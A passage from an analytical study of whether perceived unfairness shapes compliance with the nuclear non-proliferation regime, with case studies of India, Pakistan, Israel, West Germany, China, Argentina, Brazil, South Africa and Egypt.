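Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman measured fairness more directly than any of these researchers, but they studied how states negotiate rather than whether states comply. *Bargaining over Weapons* covers 20 arms-control negotiations, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. Albin and Druckman rated how far each one followed principles of procedural justice, such as fair representation and openness, and of distributive justice, meaning a fair division of benefits and burdens. They then looked at how effective the negotiations were.

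Fair procedure was strongly related to effectiveness in the bilateral talks but had no detectable relationship with it in the multilateral ones. The bilateral result depends largely on half of the cases, or about five negotiations. In the multilateral talks, distributive justice was associated with more substantial agreements. Because the NPT is a multilateral treaty, these findings give some support to the view that a fairer division of benefits would help it, and less to the view that fairer procedure would.

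With ten cases in each group, only a very strong correlation, above about 0.63, would be statistically significant by the usual test. Fair procedure could therefore matter in multilateral talks without showing up in these results. The pattern may also not be general, because the same approach applied to environmental negotiations gave nearly the reverse, with fair procedure helping in multilateral talks and hindering in bilateral ones. Cause and effect are uncertain too, since two governments that already want an agreement will probably treat each other well while they negotiate it.

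### Few proliferators and no measure of belief

None of the studies of weapons programmes measures whether governments saw the rules as legitimate. They use NPT membership, other states' violations, dependence on the United States or the number of American warheads instead. A researcher could try adding Finke and Risse's scores for UN speeches to Kaplow's data to see whether the governments that complained most about discrimination were the most likely to start a programme.

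A study that used the speeches to predict weapons programmes would have almost no cases. The speeches begin in 1993 and Kaplow's data end in 2010, and in those years he records only one NPT member, Syria, starting a programme. Even over the whole period from 1968, he counts only 16 states with active programmes apart from the five nuclear-weapon states, and only nine of these were NPT members at some point while their programmes ran. Scheinman (2021) likewise argues that so few states have built nuclear weapons that scholars know more about why states abstain than about why they seek them. Historians also disagree about when some programmes began and ended, because programmes are secret, and with so few cases a single revised date can change a result.

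A better test would use decisions on which many states have differed, such as whether to accept the Additional Protocol. About a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by 2024. Researchers could compare how soon each state accepted the protocol with how strongly it had complained about discrimination beforehand, controlling for its nuclear industry and alliances. This would test Knopf's claim that resentful states refuse new duties, but not whether resentment leads a state to build a bomb. The best evidence on that question is in the records of individual governments.

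## States that stayed outside: India, Pakistan and Israel

India and Pakistan both call the NPT discriminatory. India has largely kept its nuclear technology to itself, but the scientist who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme sold centrifuges to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Israel, the third nuclear-armed state that never joined, seldom complains about the treaty.

### India's refusal and the 1974 explosion

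India at first wanted a non-proliferation treaty. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998) recalls that it called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory agreement against proliferation in 1965. Singh, who was advising India's prime minister on defence and foreign affairs when he wrote the article, describes how the country's security worsened in those years. China attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in October 1964. India sought international security guarantees, found none, and began to study an underground nuclear explosion of its own. In 1968 it decided not to sign the NPT.

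India's fear of China and its resentment of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms both gave it reason not to sign, so its refusal doesn't show how much each mattered. The two motives were also linked, because China was one of the five states the treaty favoured. Nobody offered India an unfair treaty that would have disarmed China or a fair one that would have left China armed, and only its response to such an offer could have shown the weight of each motive.

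On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had agreed to build in 1955, before the IAEA existed, in return for a promise of peaceful use. The test broke India's commitments to Canada and the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Although the NPT did not bind India, *NPT as an antifragile system* (Smetana and O'Mahoney, 2021) argues that India would not have worked so hard to present the test as peaceful unless it thought an international norm already existed. That is plausible, but calling the test peaceful also helped India argue that it had kept its supply contracts.

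The first reactions were mixed. The head of France's atomic energy commission sent congratulations, which France later withdrew, and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told his department not to issue a strong statement. Canada cut off all nuclear assistance at once, suspended other aid except food, and did not resume nuclear cooperation until 2010. The United States began to demand safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities in return for fuel for the Tarapur power station, which the original contract had not required. Congress argued over these shipments for years, and in 1980 the Senate let one go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

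The test also led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). A smaller body, the Zangger Committee, had already begun listing the goods that NPT members should sell only under safeguards. France was a major exporter outside the treaty, so the United States sought a wider group that could include it. The NSG's first guidelines, dated 1978, asked members to "exercise restraint" in selling sensitive technology, mainly plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. By then France had cancelled deals with South Korea and Pakistan, and France and West Germany had stopped exporting reprocessing plants. The group's 1992 rule requiring full safeguards cut India off from most of the remaining nuclear trade.

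### "Nuclear apartheid" and the tests of 1998

India tested five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and this time declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Jaswant Singh's defence of the tests became the best-known statement of the Indian complaint. He said that nuclear weapons protected the nuclear powers and their allies, from Vancouver to Vladivostok, while Africa and southern Asia had no such protection. He asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West. He called this difference in standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", and said that India would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

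Singh also gave reasons for the timing. In 1995 the NPT's members made the treaty permanent, which in his view legitimised the five arsenals for ever. A 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests included a clause that it could take effect only after 44 named countries, including India, had joined. Meanwhile, China was helping Pakistan's nuclear programme without being penalised. Singh said that the clause on the 44 countries violated the law of treaties by imposing obligations on a state that had refused them. The argument is weak because the clause lets India keep the test ban from taking effect but doesn't bind India to it.

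It is harder to judge how far unfairness caused the tests. Singh himself writes that "only its national interest" had guided India's nuclear decisions. But he also says that India could have kept an untested option in a world that had not formally legitimised the weapons of others, which would make unfairness part of the cause. The timing of an earlier test plan partly supports this. A different governing party prepared a test in late 1995, months after the NPT became permanent, and called it off when the United States noticed. But India's worries about China and Pakistan were just as pressing that year.

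Others doubted that India tested out of principle. A critic in Himal Southasian wrote that India was militarily more secure in 1998 than ten years before, and that the fight against "nuclear apartheid" had nothing to do with the decision to test. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that security required nuclear weapons, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who negotiated with Singh after the tests, gives the rules more weight. In a book chapter that Brookings (2016) has put online, he calls the tests a product of long-festering differences over the non-proliferation rules.

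Much of this evidence fits a desire for recognition, which differs from a desire for fairness. A government that wants fairness should be satisfied if all states disarm or the rules treat them alike, but one that wants recognition may be satisfied once it has joined the privileged group.

### How India came to follow the suppliers' rules

After the tests, the Security Council passed Resolution 1172 and the United States imposed sanctions, most of which it lifted in 2001. In January 2004 the United States offered India more cooperation in civilian nuclear energy, space and high technology, and asked for tighter export controls in return. In mid-2005 India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction that controls exports, re-exports, transit and brokering. In the preamble, India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state, a status the NPT denies it. India also promises there not to help other countries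 make nuclear weapons, in words close to Article I of the treaty, which places that duty on the five recognised nuclear powers.

In July 2005, weeks after India passed the law, President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. Bush needed Congress to change American law, which it did in December 2006, and the IAEA to approve a safeguards agreement, which it did in August 2008. He also needed the NSG to exempt India from the 1992 rule. The group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could block the exemption.

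Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections when the group met in Vienna that September. They wanted trade to end automatically if India tested again, and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption. The American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, lobbied foreign officials by telephone, and the meeting ran into a third day. Bush reportedly called China's president before the last session, and the Chinese delegation did not attend it, according to Pacific Forum (2019). Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were the last to give way. One diplomat told Reuters that nobody clapped when they did, and another asked whether the NPT was dead.

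The exemption is based on seven steps that India had taken or promised. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lists these steps and describes them as voluntary. The table compares them with earlier Indian policy.

| What India promised | Was it new? | What India kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civilian from military facilities | Yes | The choice of which to call civilian |
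| Accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian ones | Largely; a few imported reactors already had them | Military facilities without inspection |
| Sign an Additional Protocol for civilian facilities | Yes | Military facilities outside the protocol |
| Withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | No | Its own plants |
| Run an effective export-control system | Partly; the 2005 law extended older rules | Its own licensing decisions |
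| Follow the NSG's guidelines and control lists | Yes | A right to be consulted on changes, but no vote |
| Continue its pause in testing and support talks on a ban on making bomb material | No; it had announced both in 1998 | Freedom to go on making the material |

Two of the seven promises repeated existing policy, and none limited the size of India's arsenal. New Zealand declared that another Indian test would void the exemption, but the text provides only for members to meet and consult. Members would need consensus to stop supplies, so a single friendly member could keep the trade going. Varadarajan (2008) reported that Indian officials took some comfort from this. The real deterrent is US law, which ends American nuclear trade with India after a test unless the president intervenes.

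After the exemption, India sought to join all four supplier groups. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Australia Group* (2018). China could not block these entries because it belongs to none of the three groups, but it is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), where India's application failed in June 2016. Informa Connect lists China, New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents. India was still seeking support ten years later, when Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" during a visit by Prime Minister Modi, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

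The exemption brought India less than either side had expected. American companies had hoped to sell reactors, but a 2010 Indian law kept them away by exposing suppliers to heavy claims after an accident. ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026) reports that a new law, the SHANTI Act, has eased those terms. The main gain so far has been uranium. Canada, which had punished India most severely in 1974, signed a C$2.6 billion supply agreement in March 2026.

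### Did India accept the norms, or take payment?

Between 1974 and 2004, India mostly kept its nuclear technology to itself, although suppliers did not reward it for doing so. This restraint is the best evidence for the reading that India gradually came to believe in non-proliferation, but it required little sacrifice. India would not have benefited much from another nuclear-armed state, and a sale would have angered Washington and possibly Moscow. In the early 1990s, India considered selling Iran a research reactor but dropped the idea under American pressure.

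The other reading is that the United States used incentives to get India to adopt rules that already suited it. The sequence of events supports this view, since Washington offered technology, India tightened its controls, and Washington then made the larger offer of nuclear trade. India also refused the terms that would have constrained it most, including a binding promise not to test and inspection of its whole programme. A country that already has the bomb benefits when others find it harder to get one, so the NSG's lists served Indian interests whatever India thought of the group.

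India has worked hard to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), although it can already buy fuel and reactors without joining, so material benefits alone don't explain the effort. Membership would give it a say in the rules and a place among the states that make them. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008) welcomed the exemption as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and its standing as a state with advanced nuclear technology. India seems to have objected more to its own rank in the nuclear order than to the order having ranks. Indian diplomats still call for all states to disarm. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008), which won India the exemption, also repeated its commitment to the "non-discriminatory" elimination of nuclear weapons.

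In the earlier worked example, the American offer raised G, the benefits of following the rules. It may also have raised L, because it ended treatment that Indians found insulting. Since both may have changed at once, we can't tell from India's record after 2005 which one affected India's compliance.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan also calls the NPT discriminatory, but its policy has followed India's. It began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and tested in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. For decades it said it would sign the NPT if India did, which shows that it was more worried about India than about the treaty's unequal terms.

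Pakistan's exports of nuclear technology did far more damage to the non-proliferation regime than its own bomb did. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch supplier to the European enrichment company Urenco, brought centrifuge designs home in the 1970s and bought the parts from foreign firms. From the late 1980s he used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received a warhead design. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, saying he had acted without authority, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. He could hardly have supplied North Korea for years without help from somebody in the army, but how much the army's leaders knew is still disputed.

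Khan is one of the few proliferators on record as resenting the nuclear order. In 1979 he wrote to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* asking whether God had appointed the Americans and the British guardians of the world. He also made a great deal of money. The Libyan contract alone was reportedly worth about $100 million. His anger may have helped him justify the trade to himself, but many other Pakistanis shared that anger without selling nuclear technology, so anger alone can't explain his sales.

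Iran, Libya and North Korea breached the NPT when they bought from Khan's network, because they had promised not to seek help with nuclear weapons. Pakistan was outside the treaty and had made no promise to withhold such help. It closed much of this gap in September 2004 by passing its own export-control law, which covers re-exports and Pakistanis working abroad and allows prison terms of up to 14 years. The law came seven months after Khan's confession and five months after the Security Council required every state to have such controls. Pakistan probably acted more because of the network's exposure and the risk of sanctions than because its beliefs had changed.

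Pakistan now argues that its conduct since then entitles it to the same treatment as India. Ahmed and Khan, both serving Pakistani diplomats, make this case in *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*. They point out that Pakistan has all its civilian plants under safeguards, has matched its export lists to the NSG's, and has offered India a bilateral ban on testing. They add that India's Additional Protocol covers only reports on exports and gives inspectors no wider access. They want every applicant for NSG membership to be judged by the same criteria. Their account of Pakistan's record omits the sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which most suppliers would put first.

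When Canada signed its uranium agreement with India, Pakistan's foreign ministry called it "yet another country-specific exception", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Pakistan Expresses Concern Over Uranium Supply Agreement Between Canada And India* (2026). The ministry also objected that India has limited uranium of its own, so every tonne it imports for power stations frees a domestic tonne for weapons. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that India has used the freed uranium this way. Pakistan has had some favours too, as China has kept building reactors there since joining the NSG in 2004, on the ground that it had agreed to do so earlier.

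The one visible effect of resentment over the Indian exemption has been Pakistan's refusal, since 2009, to allow negotiations in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs. Pakistan cites the exemption as a reason. This is what one would expect from Knopf's argument, because a state that feels cheated is refusing a new duty. But Pakistan would have reason to refuse even if it didn't feel cheated, since a ban would preserve India's lead in existing stocks. Pakistan has meanwhile kept its export controls, although it has received neither an exemption nor membership.

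### Israel's silence

Israel built its nuclear weapons with a French-supplied reactor at Dimona and probably had its first by 1967. It has never confirmed having them. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding under which Washington stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT and Israel neither tested nor declared a weapon. Israeli leaders say only that their country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

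Israel stays out of the treaty without calling it unjust. It supports non-proliferation for its neighbours and has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria to enforce it. A state can therefore stay outside the treaty without believing it is unjust.

Israel also follows most of the supplier groups' rules without belonging to the groups, partly because of American pressure. In 1991 the United States was preparing to punish Israeli transfers of missile technology to South Africa, but waived the sanctions after Israel agreed to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Israel later adopted the control lists of the nuclear, chemical and biological groups, and its 2007 law on defence exports draws on the Wassenaar list. Israel also has clear reasons of its own to follow the rules, since its exporters depend on American technology and its enemies are among the most likely buyers of the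 goods on the lists.

Other governments complain more about the great powers' lenient treatment of Israel's arsenal than about its exports. American laws passed after 1974 to cut aid to states with unsafeguarded weapons programmes have hurt Pakistan but never Israel. In 1995 Arab states agreed to extend the NPT permanently, together with a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but Israel has stayed away from the annual UN conference on such a zone. In September 2026 India, which also has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, hosted a meeting in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large developing countries. The group called on "all invited parties" to attend the conference in good faith, according to The Sentinel's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration Stresses Nuclear Disarmament, Women's Role in Peace* (2026).

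The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 sharpened the contrast, because Israel, a nuclear-armed state that never joined the NPT, bombed inspected sites in a member state. One defence is that Iran had broken a commitment Israel never made, but this argument again favours states that make no commitments.

### Can violations strengthen the rules?

Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that having to deal with India made the regime healthier. They borrow the word "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for systems that improve under moderate stress, as muscles do. They combine it with an old idea from sociology, that a community restates its rules when it condemns someone for breaking them. A violation may lead members to condemn it together, settle what the rule means, draw a clearer line between insiders and outsiders, and create new rules. Smetana and O'Mahoney count the regime as stronger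 if the new features serve its original goals or if more states join, and as weaker if members lower its aims or leave.

They find all four effects after India's 1974 test. Before the test, most governments treated enrichment and reprocessing as ordinary peaceful activities, open to any NPT member under safeguards. Afterwards the suppliers agreed that they could restrict both. Joining the treaty had also meant accepting more restrictions than outsiders faced, but from December 1976 Canada limited its nuclear sales to NPT members and states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The United States and Canada used the supply of fuel and reactors to press hesitant governments to ratify. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

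Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Only a small group of countries openly criticised the test, so there was little joint condemnation. Italy ratified on the same day as West Germany and three other members of the European Community, which had been waiting for a safeguards agreement between their own nuclear agency and the IAEA. They might have ratified about then without the Indian test. Restricting enrichment technology also achieves less if many states could have built centrifuges themselves, as Kemp's history suggests. The creation of the NSG is the clearest result of the test, but it is also one of the chief grievances of the non-aligned states, so the regime lost some legitimacy as it gained enforcement.

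Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that a regime can absorb only so many shocks at once, and only if its members are willing to condemn and punish the offender. The two violators they study, India and later Iraq, were outsiders or in disgrace, and they doubt that the regime would respond as well if one of its leading members broke the rules.

The 2008 exemption falls within that last limit, because the United States, which had started the NSG in response to India's 1974 test, led the effort to excuse India from the group's central rule. Smetana and O'Mahoney mention the US-India agreement among several recent shocks that did not destroy the regime, but they apply a higher standard than survival to the 1974 test. By that standard, the exemption looks like a loss, since the suppliers relaxed their aims for one buyer and blurred the line between members and outsiders.

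Critics said at the time that the exemption rewarded defiance. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom went further and said it violated the NPT. That is doubtful, because Article III requires safeguards only on the material supplied, and the condition India failed to meet came from the NSG's guidelines. Rizwana Abbasi, a Pakistani scholar, called the exemption a dangerous precedent. In *Emerging Security Trends and Legitimacy of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, she traces the regime's loss of legitimacy mainly to the conduct of the great powers. In 2007, while the Indian exemption was still under discussion, Israel circulated a paper proposing general criteria under which a state outside the treaty could buy nuclear goods, an early sign that others would ask for the same treatment.

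India's example doesn't give other states much of an incentive to build a bomb. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for its exemption, and got it largely because Washington wanted a partner against China. Pakistan and Israel, which had also stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons, got nothing comparable. No state has left the NPT since India received its exemption in 2008.

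The exemption has done more to reduce the value of NPT membership. Australia used to refuse to sell uranium to India because India had not signed the NPT. India had still not signed when the two governments finalised a supply deal in July 2026 (Mukherji, 2026, *Can Australian uranium fuel India's nuclear future without sparking arms race?*).

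## Critics that joined: West Germany, China, Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Egypt

India called the NPT's terms unjust and obtained nuclear trade without joining. West Germany, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and China also called the terms unjust, but they joined. China had objected even though the treaty allowed it to have nuclear weapons. South Africa, which had stayed out mainly to keep the option of building a bomb, also joined. The treaty still had separate rules for nuclear-weapon states and other members when each of these six countries joined, so something other than fairer terms must have changed their conduct.

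### West Germany

West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but its leaders bitterly opposed the NPT. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1967), the finance minister objected to a treaty "imposed on us". The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their secrets while American and British competitors stayed exempt. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, said West Germany was reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons permanently without some progress towards German reunification.

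Some of the files from this dispute come close to showing a government's private reasons for accepting a rule. After Soviet troops crushed the Prague Spring in August 1968, Chancellor Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. The replies appear in the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. The disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, thought the damage would be "objectively low". The ambassador to NATO, Wilhelm Grewe, thought the alliance would gain if the treaty failed, but admitted that the alliance would come under severe stress if the missing German signature caused the failure. In July, Brandt (1968) had argued in *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* that the credibility of détente, the easing of relations with the Soviet bloc, was at stake. He wrote that others would regret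 hesitation by Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden, but that it would change nothing.

These officials were weighing consequences, as Hurd would expect of a state that acts out of interest. An American diplomat reported in 1967 that none of the 50 or 60 top politicians and officials in Bonn supported the treaty. But they were debating whether to sign it, and West Germans could resent the treaty while still accepting that their country would not build nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, said in 1969 that there was no question of West Germany producing its own. He was reassuring his American counterpart, so his statement alone is weak evidence, but the government also supported the general principle of non-proliferation.

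Washington made concessions on some of the complaints. It worked West German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center's summary of the 1967 briefing paper. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, so that their companies would carry a similar burden. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* records that Bonn also asked Washington to confirm its reading of the treaty on points such as freedom of research and the burden of proof. But the coalition stayed deadlocked until the election of September 1969 made Brandt chancellor. His government signed that November, and West Germany ratified in May 1975. The German Mission to the UN now describes a "hard fought debate" that ended when the country concluded that membership best served its security.

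The critics continued to dispute the rules after joining. *The Role of Justice in Compliance Behavior*, a case study by Fey, Melamud and Müller, attributes West Germany's "contested compliance" between the 1960s and the 1980s to its sense of injustice. Showing that the grievance caused this conduct would also require a comparison with a country that had a similar nuclear industry but no grievance.

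The sharpest conflict of those years began in June 1975, eight weeks after West Germany ratified the NPT, when it agreed to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil was outside the treaty, but the sale was lawful because the IAEA would inspect everything supplied. The Ford and Carter administrations feared that Brazil would copy the equipment in a secret plant, but West Germany refused to cancel the sale. Krause (2005), in *German Nuclear Export Policy and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, recalls that some Germans saw their country as defending the agreed nuclear order against unilateral American changes to the rules.

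That is a complaint about fairness, but Krause thinks it conveniently matched the interests of Siemens and the nuclear research centres. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra 2021), which draws on extensive archival research, finds that West Germany wanted to strengthen the governing coalition, help the nuclear industry and promote its technology, and does not list fairness as a motive. "Contested compliance" describes West Germany's behaviour well, but Bonn probably used the grievance to defend a sale it already wanted.

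Pressure and embarrassment seem to have changed German export policy. In 1978 an American law made it almost impossible for companies that relied on American fuel or technology to export enrichment and reprocessing plants. Krause writes that the German government never encouraged such sales outside the Western world after that. Illicit exports continued, however. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* describes how Swiss authorities in 1986 seized blueprints and three autoclaves, vessels for heating uranium compounds, in a case linked to Pakistan's enrichment programme and a German firm. Bonn thoroughly reformed its controls in 1989 and 1992, after it became known that German companies had built a chemical weapons plant in Libya and supplied Iraq's weapons programmes.

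### China

In the 1960s China's declared policy was to support the spread of nuclear weapons as a way of "breaking the hegemony of the superpowers", according to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*. It denounced the NPT as discriminatory, and in the 1980s it helped Pakistan's weapons programme, which would have violated the treaty had China been a member. When China joined in March 1992, it kept its whole arsenal and gave up only the freedom to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

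Concern for its status best explains when China decided to join the treaty. It announced the decision in August 1991, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France had said in June that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states outside. Status may also explain why China signed the ban on nuclear tests in 1996. Many non-aligned governments had condemned its last tests, and it signed even though the ban put it at a disadvantage to the United States, which had carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45. China has still not ratified the ban.

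American pressure mattered more on missiles. Washington imposed sanctions in 1991 over Chinese transfers of missile technology to Pakistan and lifted them in 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. That September the United States agreed to sell Taiwan 150 fighter aircraft. In 1993 it concluded that China had again sent missile parts to Pakistan and imposed new sanctions, which it lifted in 1994 after another promise. The cycle repeated in 2000 and 2001. China kept making promises in response to sanctions, but it treated some of them as political bargains that depended on how Washington behaved, especially towards Taiwan. It published missile export rules only in 2002.

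China also had commercial reasons to cooperate. In 1997 it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and in 1998 the United States let American companies sell reactors to China under a 1985 agreement that had never been used. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it was planning many more reactors and had an interest in secure supplies. Membership also gave it a veto, which it later used against India.

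The Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint* summarises a book in which Evan Medeiros gives American diplomacy a "significant and enduring role" in China's recognition that proliferation was dangerous. This implies that American pressure may eventually have changed China's beliefs as well as its conduct. Gill and Medeiros also point to domestic influences in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. A government that employs more arms-control specialists may come to share some of their views, though it also gets better at negotiating.

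China's export-control law of 2020 combined the country's rules on exporting nuclear, military and dual-use goods in one statute. It meets many of the standards that the United States had urged China to adopt for decades. Article 48 also lets China retaliate against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm Chinese security or interests, and China accuses the United States of doing this with its restrictions on chips.

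### Argentina and Brazil

Brazil's diplomats said in the early 1970s that the NPT would freeze the world's distribution of power, and Argentina raised much the same objections. Both countries developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection. Brazil had hoped to rely on American fuel, but the United States tightened its supply policy after India's 1974 nuclear test. According to the Wilson Center, this convinced Brazilians that they needed their own enrichment, so they turned to West Germany. Brazil's armed forces also ran a secret programme.

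In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. That December both governments signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under safeguards. It took effect on 4 March 1994, the date the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor gives for Brazil's safeguards. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

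ABACC's rules were about as strict as those Argentina and Brazil had refused for more than twenty years, but they applied equally to both countries, with no privileged class. Each country also gained the right to send experts into its rival's nuclear plants, which NPT membership alone would not have given it. Neither government had to tell its public or its generals that it had given in to the United States.

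Psychological research suggests why this might matter. *Justice and Negotiation* (Druckman and Wagner, 2015) describes an experiment in which people playing lawyers for a homeowner and a contractor negotiated over a swimming pool. The fairer they rated the process, the more willing they were to accept the deal. In field studies of mediation, the perceived fairness of the procedure predicted long-term compliance better than satisfaction with the agreement did. Governments are not individuals, and these disputes were far smaller than a nuclear rivalry. But Albin and Druckman found a similar link in bilateral arms talks, and the talks that produced ABACC were bilateral.

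The rival explanation is that the new governments had different aims from the old ones. Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. Krause reports that Brazil's secret programme was short of money and ended in 1990 under a civilian government. Presidents Menem of Argentina and Collor of Brazil, who took office in 1989 and 1990, wanted foreign credit and technology for their economic reforms. The political scientist Etel Solingen argued that governments which open their economies tend to give up nuclear ambitions because suspicion abroad reduces their trade and investment.

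Argentina and Brazil probably accepted full inspection because of economic reform, and first accepted it through a system of their own because they resented the NPT. The return to democracy explains too little by itself, since their military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980 and the elected governments that followed went on rejecting the NPT for years. Economic reform fits the dates better. But if the two governments had only wanted to please lenders and suppliers, they could have joined the NPT in 1991, which would have pleased Washington more. Instead, they spent years building their own system.

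The NPT added few practical duties for these states by the time they joined. Even so, Brazil's Congress approved accession only on the understanding that the nuclear-weapon states would take effective steps to eliminate their arsenals.

### South Africa

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) counts four states that have given up nuclear weapons: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and South Africa. The first three inherited Soviet weapons, but South Africa had built its own. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in early 1990. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and revealed the programme only in 1993.

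South Africa joined the NPT before majority rule began in 1994. It had complained about its treatment, particularly after the IAEA's board gave its seat to Egypt in 1977, but fairness had little to do with its decision to join. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and President de Klerk wanted to end the isolation that apartheid had brought. Some white leaders may also have wanted to keep the bomb from a future black government.

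The African National Congress government elected that year became a much stronger critic of nuclear inequality, but it helped broker the 1995 agreement that made the NPT permanent and accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002. It has also kept the highly enriched uranium from the old bombs, which is under inspection, despite American requests to give it up.

### Egypt

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but refused to ratify it unless Israel joined too. It dropped this condition in 1981. By then President Sadat had made peace with Israel and moved towards the West, and he wanted reactors that Western suppliers would sell only to NPT members. Egypt therefore accepted the treaty's obligations even though Israel kept its unsafeguarded arsenal, the inequality Egypt objected to most. Egypt did not get Western reactors, but Russia is now building four there.

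Egypt had leverage in 1995 because the nuclear-weapon states wanted to extend the NPT without a divisive vote. It has since argued that the resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons was an integral part of the deal to extend the treaty. In 2013 it walked out of an NPT meeting to protest at the lack of progress, but it stayed in the treaty. Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Egypt again called for every state in the region to join the NPT and accept safeguards. At a UN conference on the proposed zone, Egypt asked for the final document of the 2026 review conference to include concrete steps, according to UNIDIR's *Middle East WMD-Free Zone Documents Depository*. The review conference did not adopt a final document.

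Egypt's membership gives it a legal basis for demanding that Israel accept the same duties. Leaving would weaken that claim and put its reactors and American aid at risk. The IAEA reported in 2005 that Egypt had failed to declare some small experiments, but its board did not find Egypt in breach.

### Refusing the Additional Protocol

Brazil and Egypt meet their main treaty obligations but refuse the Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary, so states can refuse it in protest with few consequences. Refusal is also useful to governments that expect each concession to lead to another demand.

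Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. The position had not softened by May 2026, when Brazil (2026) told the review conference that Additional Protocols were "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and could not be a condition for using treaty rights. It also cited ABACC's 35 years of work as sufficient assurance, and said that the IAEA had consistently found no diversion of declared material, though that finding does not rule out undeclared material.

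Brazil has interests to protect as well as a principled objection to unfair rules. In 2004 it hid parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors behind panels, saying it wanted to protect the design. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine and has been negotiating special inspection procedures for the fuel since 2022. Brazil would therefore have reason to refuse inspectors wider access even if the nuclear powers disarmed.

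Egypt says it will not accept more inspection while Israel's facilities go uninspected. Here too the protest serves an interest, because the inspection protocol is one of the few things Egypt can still withhold. It has refused to sign the treaty banning chemical weapons on the same reasoning.

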